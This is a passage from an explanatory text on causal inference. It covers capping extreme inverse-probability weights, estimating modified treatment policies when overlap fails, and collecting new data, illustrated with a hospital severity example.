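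The third check is to limit or remove the largest weights and see whether the estimate changes. Suppose doctors treat 80% of severe patients but only 1% of mild ones, so 1,000 patients include 400 treated severe cases and five treated mild ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives these expected results:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated survival if everyone is treated | Effective sample size |
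|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.75 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 43 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 137 |
| Mild patients excluded | 0.60 | 400 |

Between the first row and the last, the estimate moves from the correct value for all patients to the correct value for severe patients only, so the analyst can't treat the last row as a more precise version of the first. The first row depends heavily on five people, and one more death among them would lower its estimate by 0.10.

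Limiting the weights is safer when extreme values are possible but rare. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) proves that limiting a doubly robust estimator's weights adds no bias in large samples if extreme weights are rare enough for the average squared weight to be finite.

When the checks fail, the analyst can instead estimate the effect of a smaller change in policy. Raising mild patients' chance of treatment from 1% to 2% gives treated mild patients a weight of 2, compared with 100 under a policy of treating everyone. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) describes how such modified policies can avoid overlap problems at every step of a longitudinal study. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, offer a diagnostic for choosing a modified policy that the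 data can support. The effect of the smaller change may be a poor guide to the effect of treating everyone.

Otherwise, someone has to collect new data. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) suggests choosing new cases from the region without overlap, based partly on how well existing data can predict outcomes there. In the severity-score example, the hospital could randomise the drug among patients with a score of 4, if doctors considered it safe. That would replace the prediction at score 4 with data, but score 5 would still require extrapolation.
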